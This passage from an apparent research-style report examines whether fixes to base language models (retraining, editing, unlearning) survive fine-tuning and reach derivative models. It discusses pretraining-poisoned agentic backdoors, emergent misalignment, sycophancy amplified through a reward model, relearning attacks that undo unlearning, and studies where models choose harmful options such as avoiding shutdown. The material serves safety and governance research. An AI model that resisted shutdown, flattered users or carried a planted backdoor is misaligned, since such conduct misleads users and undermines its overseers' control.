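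The word "AI" still became more common when the researchers replaced the reward model with each of four made by other groups, even though all four scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. In the reverse experiment, they trained ordinary models without the habit, using a reward model trained on the biased rankings. The share of answers with "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in another. In a further test of selection, having the biased pattern in 5% of the preference data was enough to produce the effect.

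Hahm and colleagues built the link between the word and good answers into the starting model, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. But if a base model wrote its clearest answers when it agreed with the user, a developer could make it more sycophantic while every measure of answer quality improved.

### Behaviour that the base model barely shows

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues reported that a behaviour planted in pretraining data barely showed in a base model with 4 billion weights, but appeared on about 92% of triggered test prompts after clean post-training. A prompt counted if the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

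Tests of a base model can therefore miss how its derivatives will behave, even if every later developer uses clean data. More tests of the same kind can't completely solve this problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give the same answer to every input and still behave differently after the same harmless update. The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces them.

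The publisher of a base model could fine-tune and test a few derivatives, but couldn't anticipate everything that thousands of other developers might do. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a model's safety documentation cover only the exact release its developers tested. Anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model would have to evaluate it again.

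### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiments, the examples were code with security holes. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

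A leading explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and post-training then trains it to act as a helpful assistant. Secretly insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training on it makes the model act more like the malicious character.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the strongest evidence for this. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that represented such characters. Adding these directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Fine-tuning normally produced misbehaviour in 27.7% of cases, but the rate fell to zero when the researchers deleted the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, using the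 same kind of projection as in the three-arrow example. When they applied the projection to the weight updates instead, the rate was 26.6%. Again, finding a behaviour in the activations didn't show which changes to the weights a developer should block.

The features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens seem to come from ordinary pretraining text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared four models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found that it strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. A search of one million web documents traced these features to stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. The effect therefore depended on the examples' format or AI-written phrasing as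 well as their subject matter.

The villain explanation doesn't fit every case. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5, training a LoRA adapter moved the model towards the malicious character, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct, which would be a new flaw in addition to the tendency it already had.

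The base model's ability to represent a villain is hardly a flaw, since a novelist might want it. The experiments show that fine-tuning can draw on something that was already in the model but that the model hadn't acted on. Unlike a dormant bug, it may be part of a useful skill, so removing it from the base model could remove the skill too.

### New damage from harmless data

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals a little, even when the developer isn't trying to affect safety. In experiments on five model families and four everyday tasks, *SafeGene* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 32.2% to 39.9%. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that typical harmless data did modest damage, but that harmless examples could weaken refusals substantially if they required a large enough change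 in the model's behaviour.

Such figures also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answered safety questions with incoherent text, which automated judges could not rate reliably. Changing the test or the judge could change whether researchers concluded that fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

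Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of new damage in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four assistants on advice that was good in its own setting, then tested them where the same advice would be bad. For example, researchers should often keep and share their data so that others can check the results, but an app developer shouldn't treat users' personal data that way. The team trained one version of each assistant on 1,000 examples for each of three subjects, after removing the few that an AI judge considered misaligned.

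| Good advice in training | Tested on | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four assistants. The damage was clearest for equality and privacy, where the original models almost never gave misaligned answers. On physical safety, the two Llama models gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning mostly worsened an existing flaw.

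The researchers had an AI model write the training examples and test questions in matching pairs, which probably made the effect larger than usual. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They also found a weaker form of the problem in Dolly, a public fine-tuning dataset. They picked out 391 harmless examples that ask the model to choose between options, for example which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more likely to choose unfairly between groups of people than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

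Here the examples were good and the damage was narrow, unlike in emergent misalignment, where bad examples make a model worse in many areas. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The internal directions for the three kinds of misbehaviour were also nearly at right angles, so the models had not acquired a single malicious character.

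The flaw was new, but its cause was partly inherited. Before fine-tuning, the assistants' activations for the training questions and the matching test questions were already very similar, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions, as the gradient-overlap rule predicts. Making the activations less similar during training reduced the damage in most cases. A model that represented the two settings more differently might have learned the same advice without misapplying it.

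Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help on the privacy task, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. Adding just 50 examples of good advice about users' privacy returned the rate to its starting level. But a developer fine-tuning a model on research data would first have to guess that privacy was the subject at risk.

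## Repairing a base model, and whether the repair survives fine-tuning

Apache fixed Log4Shell by changing a few places in Log4j's code, and any program later built with the final release had the whole fix. A publisher who wants to repair a base model has four main options: retrain it on changed data, train it further, edit particular facts, or make it unlearn something. None reliably changes one behaviour without changing others. Other developers who then fine-tune the repaired model change its weights again and can undo the repair without noticing.

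### Four ways to repair a model

Retraining is the most thorough option and by far the most expensive. The publisher removes or rewrites documents that seem to teach the flaw, or adds documents that teach better behaviour, and repeats pretraining from random weights. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report that each run of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion weights, took about 20,000 hours of H100 chip time, which is more than two years on a single chip. Every weight comes out different, so the new model may have new flaws. Chang and colleagues found that merely repeating a pretraining run could change which harmful requests the finished assistant failed to refuse.

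Further training adjusts the existing weights using examples of the behaviour the publisher wants. It may change every weight, usually by a small amount. Tice and colleagues completed a round of preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers in five hours, using six newer chips. According to the gradient-overlap rule, such training also changes answers to other inputs that rely on the same weights.

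For knowledge editing, the publisher supplies a list of facts and the answers the model should give. The best-known methods change MLP weights in a few layers, a choice that owes much to causal tracing. MEMIT can write thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit adds a safeguard for what the model already knows. If a layer multiplies each input k by a table of weights W, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that

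Δk = 0

for inputs that carry knowledge worth keeping. The layer's output for those inputs, (W + Δ)k, is then the same as before. In the two-weight model used earlier, if every input to protect is a multiple of (1, 0), the edit may change only the second weight. Editing needs little data or computing power, but it suits wrong facts better than bad habits, since nobody can write out sycophancy as a list of facts.

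Unlearning needs a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set of material to keep. Most methods adjust the weights to minimise

a × (forget loss) + b × (retain loss)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The simplest method, gradient ascent, has no retain loss. It runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model's error on the forget set grows, and it has no natural stopping point. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used it to remove 100 facts about little-known historical events from Llama-3.2-3B. The model forgot all of them, but it also failed every question about the facts it was supposed to keep and could no longer write usable answers. Other methods push the model's activations towards a random direction when it processes the forget set, or teach it a stock reply such as "No idea".

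### What tests of a repaired model can show

Each of the six tests in the Log4j patch either passes or fails, and a programmer can read the new checks to work out what happens in cases nobody tested. A test of a repaired model only estimates how often the flaw appears. If the model shows the flaw with probability p on each test prompt, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean result on 300 prompts is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, and a clean result on 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%, or a thousand failures in a million conversations.

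Even this limit holds only for prompts like those in the test. Singh and colleagues wrote 15 paraphrases of each question about a supposedly forgotten fact, and also tried each one after a few unrelated questions and answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every version. This raised the measured recall of unlearned models by up to 43% over asking each question once in its original wording.

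### Regressions

Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for regressions in six updates to open models, such as the one from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose each time, but the new versions got some questions wrong that the old ones had answered correctly. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one small programming test, the old version in each of five updates solved between 43 and 125 of the problems used for comparison, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old one had solved.

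An average can hide many such failures. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. An update then corrects 100 of its wrong answers and breaks 60 of its right ones. The score rises from 70% to 74%, but a developer whose users mostly ask questions like those 60 will find the new model worse.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which right answers an update would turn wrong. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide on multiple-choice questions. On programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No measure worked best for every task and every update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, but this helps only if it restores more right answers than it loses. Of three cases they describe in detail, only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage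 points.

These were general updates, which change far more than a targeted repair would. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested a repair aimed at one flaw. They asked a model a question and then either challenged its correct answer without giving any evidence or, if its answer was wrong, showed it a note with evidence for the right one. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. They used preference training to teach one version of each model to resist pressure, another to accept evidence, and a third to do both. These are the changes for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, in percentage points:

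| Trained to | Gives in to pressure | Accepts evidence in a reference note | Accepts the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Do both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

In the first row, the model became much more stubborn, even when it was wrong. If the publisher had tested only for sycophancy, the repair would have looked like a success.

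Training on both goals solved the problem here, but not on every dataset. On a set of mathematics problems, it made Llama 3.1 give in to pressure 11.1 points more often. On questions about little-known people and things, training only to resist pressure improved both behaviours. Qwen3 8B, which gave in least often before training, gave in more often on all four datasets after training to resist pressure. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that the neurons behind sycophancy in a smaller Qwen model also helped to correct users' false claims.

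Editing one fact can also disturb others. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures this by sampling up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links from the changed fact and counting how many correct answers become wrong. It also uses 50 unrelated questions to check that the update has not damaged the whole model. As the title indicates, changes to well-known facts spread more errors.

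### Edited facts after fine-tuning

Even a repair that passes its tests may not last. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary, unrelated tasks such as commonsense questions. They compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning usually erased many of the edits. After AlphaEdit changed 1,000 facts in Llama 2, the model gave the new answer 93.23% of the time, but only 50.45% of the time after fine-tuning with LoRA. Edits held up better in GPT-J, where the success rate fell by an average of 15.93% of its original value, compared with 39.92% for Llama 2, and in some GPT-J experiments it barely changed. Full fine-tuning generally erased more than LoRA did. Success rates usually fell more on the set of facts that required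 the model to write the new answer than on the set that only required it to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

Cheng and colleagues found that edits to common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to survive fine-tuning. When fine-tuning erased an edit, the original answer didn't always return. For example, the researchers deliberately edited a model to say, falsely, that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". So a publisher who checks only whether the old flaw has returned could miss that the repair is gone.

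Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning raised the success rate by 3.37 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with one another, so that erasing one lets another take effect.

AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.37 points and MEMIT's by 9.73. Cheng and colleagues think the cause is AlphaEdit's own safeguard, which stores edits in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, so later training can overwrite them with little effect on that knowledge. If so, the gradient-overlap rule implies that the fine-tuning examples also made some use of those directions. In the two-weight model, for example, training on multiples of (1, 0) could never change the second weight, where the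 edit is stored.

Freezing the edited layers and fine-tuning only the others damaged the edits more than fine-tuning every layer did. With 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the success rate was 96% before fine-tuning and 98% after the researchers fine-tuned every layer, but it fell to 72% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers and 66% when they fine-tuned only the edited ones. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one. Because edits failed even when the edited layers were frozen, an edit must also depend on layers the editing method never touched, so a publisher can't protect it by asking developers to leave certain weights alone.

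### Benign relearning

Unlearning can fail in a similar way. In benign relearning, harmless further training brings back material that a model had apparently forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence structure in the new training data mattered more than a shared topic, which researchers had thought was the main factor.

They used a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test was whether it could still give an author's full name when asked who was born in a certain city on a certain date. They then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless datasets:

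- Questions about the same authors in other forms, such as where a named author was born.
- Questions in the same form as the test, but about authors the model had not unlearned.

Training on the second dataset brought back more of the names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, training on questions about the same authors brought back none, even though those questions contained the forgotten names. Training on questions in the same form brought the names back within a few steps.

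This happened because unlearning mostly suppressed the opening words of the full-name answers and affected the names less. The forget set covered many details of each author's life, but its answers to the full-name questions all began with nearly the same words, along the lines of "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restored this opening, and the forgotten names came back with it. Yoon and colleagues also found that questions in the same form had gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions. Under the gradient-overlap rule, this similarity would make the answers to both kinds of question change together.

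To fix this, they paraphrased the questions before unlearning so that no single sentence pattern dominated. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased questions, the names did not return during any of the further training they tried. The model also kept more of its other knowledge because it needed fewer steps to forget.

The earlier evidence for topic was flawed because the most closely related datasets were also larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. Even training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored knowledge of Harry Potter trivia about as well as training on passages about Harry Potter. But filler text doesn't look much like a trivia question either, so sentence structure can't be the whole explanation.

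Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general one. A model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and many different inputs share the directions with the most variation. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along these dominant directions, and further training easily changes them back. For a simplified, linear model, they derive

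share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variation along a direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cσ² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one, five steps recover about 99% of the change along the first and 5% of the change along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that concentrates unlearning on minor directions. They tested it on questions about cyberattacks, which Llama 3.1 8B originally answered correctly 57.6% of the time. An existing unlearning method lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but training on part of the forget set brought it back to 55.8%. With the new method added, accuracy after that training was still 52.0%. It fell to 31.6% when they also added a technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. Training on part of the forget set is a harsher test than benign relearning because the model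 sees some of the material it was meant to forget.

### Unlearning that lasted

Singh and colleagues report a method, JensUn, that held up under further training. It teaches the model to reply "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to keep giving its original outputs on the retain set. Its main innovation is how it measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the desired ones. The usual measure, KL divergence, pushes hardest at the start, when the stock reply is still very unlikely. If the model gives the next word of that reply a probability q, the total size of the push on its logits is

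KL divergence: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence, used in JensUn: q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q)

For q = 0.01, these come to 1.98 and about 0.05. JensUn therefore changes the model gently at first, so the part of the training that preserves the model's other behaviour can keep up. Unlearning can then continue for longer without ruining the model.

The researchers applied several methods to the 100 historical facts, of which the original model could recall 76 under their strict paraphrase test. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model either on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covered the same historical events. A quality score of 0.5 means that the unlearned model's answers to general requests were as good as the original's:

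| Method | Unlearning steps | Quality | Recall after unlearning | Recall after unrelated training | Recall after training on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 400 | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 400 | 0.38 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| Random direction | 400 | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

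The two JensUn rows showed almost the same recall straight after unlearning. Only further training on the retain set revealed that 200 steps of unlearning had left much more of the knowledge in the model than 400 steps had. Singh and colleagues also trained on five paraphrases of each question, which fits Yoon's finding that varied wording makes unlearning last.

The forgetting produced by JensUn also lasted when models were stored at 8-bit and 4-bit precision, whereas reducing precision brought back refusals in one of Perplexity's retrained models. When the researchers retrained a model on the forgotten facts about two of the five historical events, its recall of the other three rose to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

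However, the 3% recall is three out of 100 questions, all in English and about five events, and the researchers tested no model with more than 8 billion weights. Removing more material was also harder. In a separate test on famous people, the model's recall on direct questions rose from 6.1% to 16.9% when the number of people to forget rose from 10 to 20. A broad tendency such as sycophancy would be harder still to unlearn this way, because it has no fixed set of answers for "No idea" to replace.

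### Repairs to the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues produced the most durable repair of a general tendency. They suspected that models learn to expect bad behaviour from AI because so much online text describes it. To test this, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and counted how often it chose the harmful one.

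The added documents reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9% on questions about the same scenarios the documents covered. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, which suggests that the model had not just learned the answers. Removing most text about AI worked less well, leaving the rate on the first set of questions at 31%.

The difference lasted through post-training. Both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included about 176,000 safety examples in all. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then chose the harmful option 34% of the time and the repaired one 9%. These differences largely remained after a further 728 million tokens of benign training on multiple-choice questions and Python programming.

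The repair did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All of the models developed it, whatever their pretraining data. The post-training safety examples were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, so they did little to address the behaviour in the test and may have been unlikely to overwrite it. The repaired models scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of ability. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

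### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

Evidence that repairing a base model can help models fine-tuned from it goes back to 2020. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* examined hate speech classifiers that flagged harmless sentences for mentioning groups such as Muslims. The researchers first trained RoBERTa on half of a hate speech dataset, penalizing it for relying on group names. They then gave it a new output layer and fine-tuned it on the other half without the penalty.

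Bias was measured as the sum of the gaps between the false alarm rate for each group's name and the overall rate. The total was 21.5 for a classifier with no first round of training, 17.7 after a first round without the penalty, and 10.0 after a first round with it, so the repair partly survived fine-tuning. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning reduced the total to 4.8, but every downstream developer would have to do this.

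The benefit did not always carry over to a different task. The researchers reduced gender bias in a model that predicted people's occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The final model was less biased than one first trained to predict occupations without bias reduction, but slightly more biased than one never trained to predict occupations. Trying to reduce several biases at once gave unstable results. Freezing the repaired weights generally didn't help, much as freezing layers failed to protect Cheng's edits.

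Steed and colleagues later found that reducing a base model's bias hardly affected the finished classifier. The results probably differ partly because Steed and colleagues projected directions out of the model's representations of words, whereas the 2020 researchers trained the model not to rely on group names while it did a similar task. The 2020 researchers also found that their training made this reliance less sensitive to small changes in the weights, so later fine-tuning was less likely to bring it back.

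### Do earlier and broader repairs last longer?

There is only weak evidence that a repair lasts longer when a publisher makes it earlier, so that later training can build on it. Tice and colleagues also added their documents only in the last 1% of base model training, using about a tenth as many. After post-training, this model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. A publisher could therefore get most of the benefit by training an existing base model a little further instead of starting again.

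Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until they introduced it, the models saw only safe text. The safety data included harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of refusals.

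With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when safety data was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% seemed better in one comparison, though the researchers favour 20% to 60% overall. Starting at 0% was best with a search procedure that avoids text the model itself marks as unsafe. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

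The case for broader repairs is stronger. Paraphrased questions made unlearning last longer in Yoon's experiments. Tice's documents presented good behaviour in many forms, from news articles to science fiction, and covered thousands of situations. Cheng and colleagues found that the edits that survived fine-tuning had changed the model's activations more than the edits that fine-tuning erased. In each case, the repair that lasted longer gave the model more than one narrow pattern to learn or forget.

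But a repair that changes more of the model can also break more of it. Nobody has compared all four kinds of repair on the same flaw, in the same model and with the same fine-tuning afterwards. Whichever kind a publisher uses, removing a birthplace from the model's memory may last for a different length of time than removing a tendency to make harmful choices. Before release, the publisher can fine-tune the repaired model on several ordinary datasets, including some whose examples resemble the repaired behaviour in form, and then repeat the tests. That would have exposed the weakness of JensUn's 200-step version, which had passed its first test with a recall of zero.

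## Why a repaired base model does not reach existing derivatives

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes a base model, W_old, to answer customers' questions about their claims. Its derivative is

D = W_old + Δ

A year later, the base model's publisher discovers that W_old is sycophantic, repairs it and releases the result as W_new. The insurer's model still gives in to customers as often as before, because its file contains the sums W_old + Δ, which the release of W_new does not change.

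When Apache released the fixed Log4j, the developers of many affected programs only had to edit a version number and rebuild. The insurer cannot get the repair that way and has to fine-tune again, starting from W_new.

### What the insurer needs to rebuild its model

A company that uses a derivative first has to hear about the flaw. Anyone can download open weights without buying anything from the publisher, so the publisher may have no list of users to warn. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a US congressional investigation of companies that use Chinese open models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. By contrast, when OpenAI decides to retire a model, it emails the customers who are using it.

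They also have to know that their model descends from W_old. The team that fine-tuned the model probably knows, but a company that bought it may not. In March 2026 the coding platform Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer worked this out within hours by intercepting the traffic from Cursor's software, which contained the model's ID in plain text. Until then, a Composer 2 user who read about a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to think it might affect Composer 2.

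Public records often don't identify a model's base clearly, even when developers fill them in. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, examined 760,460 models in July 2024 and found 16,477 cases where developers gave the base model's name without its owner. One such name was "roberta-base", which 39 models shared with the famous one. Stalnaker couldn't match the base model named in another 2,501 entries to anything on the site, and 675 models were listed as their own base.

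The insurer then needs the training data and settings it originally used. It can't recover these from the model. Subtracting W_old from D gives Δ, the changes to the weights, but not the examples that caused them. If the insurer started from another company's derivative, so that its model is W_old + Δ₁ + Δ₂, it can repeat only the training that produced Δ₂. It must wait for the other company to rebuild its derivative on the repaired base, or do without whatever Δ₁ contributed.

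The computing power needed to retrain a derivative on a repaired base model varies enormously. Training a small adapter on a few thousand examples takes little. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. If Moonshot released a repaired Kimi K2.5, Cursor would need about three times the computing power used for the original base model to repeat all of its own training on the repaired one.

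Lastly, the insurer has to test the rebuilt model from scratch, because a repaired base doesn't guarantee a repaired derivative. The two-weight model used earlier shows why. It computes w · x, and its flaw score is its output on (1, 0). Suppose the insurer's fine-tuning consists of training the model to output 2.6 on the example (0.8, 0.6), and the publisher's repair lowers the first weight from 2 to 0.5:

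| Starting point | Weights before fine-tuning | Change from fine-tuning | Weights afterwards | Flaw score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.8, 0.6) | 2.8 |
| Repaired base | (0.5, 0) | (1.76, 1.32) | (2.26, 1.32) | 2.26 |

The repair cut the base model's flaw score by three quarters, but the rebuilt derivative's score is only about a fifth lower than the old derivative's. The repair had also lowered the output on the insurer's training example, so fine-tuning had to change the weights more to reach the target output of 2.6, which brought back most of the flaw. Both derivatives output exactly 2.6 on that example, so the insurer can't detect the surviving flaw by testing only its own task. With different training data, the rebuilt model might have had almost no flaw.

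### What a version number can promise

Many software projects number their releases in three parts, such as 2.15.0. Under a common convention called semantic versioning, a change in the last part means the release only fixes bugs, a change in the middle part means it adds features without breaking existing uses, and a change in the first part means programs that use the software may stop working. Build tools rely on this convention when they accept any new release within a range.

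Maintainers sometimes break the convention by mistake, but they can check a new release against the library's interface, which is the set of functions other programs can call and the types of input and output each one has. If the release drops a function or changes what it accepts, a compiler or a test will often catch it.

Two base models can match in everything that a program can check this way, including layout, vocabulary and conversation format, yet answer the insurer's customers differently. Sheng and Lu found that even an update that raises average accuracy can make some previously correct answers wrong. A publisher could test W_new thoroughly and still be unable to promise that the insurer can safely switch to it, because the outcome depends partly on training data that the publisher has never seen.

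Developers could identify affected copies of Log4j by version number, but they can't identify flawed derivatives of a model this way. Each derivative has its own name and version numbers, and fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some derivatives and strengthened it in others.

### Hosted models and the GPT-4o rollback

The insurer avoids all this if it uses a general model that runs on the provider's servers. The provider replaces the weights once, and every customer's next message goes to the new model.

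OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline of one such replacement. OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI reduced the harm without changing any weights by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. None of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had to install anything.

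Central hosting let OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o's sycophancy reach more people, more quickly, than most software patches do, but it solved only the problem of delivery. OpenAI restored an older model instead of repairing the new one, which was possible because the flaw had arrived with a recent update. If GPT-4o had learned the behaviour in pretraining, the older version would have had it too. OpenAI also didn't need to establish exactly what had gone wrong. Its early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but had together made the model more sycophantic.

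Hosting had let OpenAI spread the flaw as efficiently as it later removed it. OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and made no special announcement. Under semantic versioning, it would probably have labelled the update a minor release.

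### Hosted fine-tunes and snapshots

A customer can also fine-tune a model on the provider's servers. The fine-tuned model depends on a snapshot, a dated version of the base model that the provider doesn't change. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot would have avoided the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it would also have missed any later repair. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* used the word "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates.

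Eventually the provider retires the snapshot, and the fine-tune stops working too. Under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026, both shut down on the same date. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that date is 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends that customers move to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new models on 6 January 2027. After that, a company can't use the service to rebuild its GPT-4o fine-tune on a newer base. It can try to get similar behaviour from a general model with written instructions, or take its training data to another provider.

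Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, planned a longer gap between the end of training and the end of use. Under its schedule for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, training could stop as early as the end of September 2026, while fine-tuned models could keep running until 31 March 2027. A customer that discovers a flaw during such a gap can keep using its model but can't train it further to remove the flaw.

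Retiring a flawed hosted base model takes it and all its hosted derivatives out of use, which no publisher of open weights can do. But customers also lose whatever they had taught their models. To limit the disruption, OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models' answers to typical requests before switching.

### Adapters loaded on a separate base

With an adapter, the base model remains a separate file. If the publisher uploaded W_new under the same name as W_old, a program that fetched the latest files under that name would load the old adapter on the repaired base. The insurer would not have to do anything and might not find out about the change.

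Adding an existing adapter to the repaired base could remove the flaw but break the product. In the two-weight example, the insurer's adapter is the change (0.8, 0.6). Adding it to the repaired base (0.5, 0) gives (1.3, 0.6), which lowers the flaw score from 2.8 to 1.3. But the output on the insurer's own example falls from 2.6 to 1.4, because the adapter made up the difference between the old base's answer and the desired one. The adapter would need retraining, which costs less than rebuilding a full model but requires the same data and tests.

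Careful developers guard against such surprises by recording the exact revision of the base model they used. They then don't receive repairs automatically, just as Java developers don't when they specify one exact version of a library. Publishers also often release a new model under a new name, and the adapter's settings will still point to the old one. Stalnaker found that Hugging Face gives every model a permanent ID, but found no developer using one to identify a base model. They used readable names, which don't update when an owner renames a model, as happened to 596 models in the data.

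### Downloaded weights and withdrawn models

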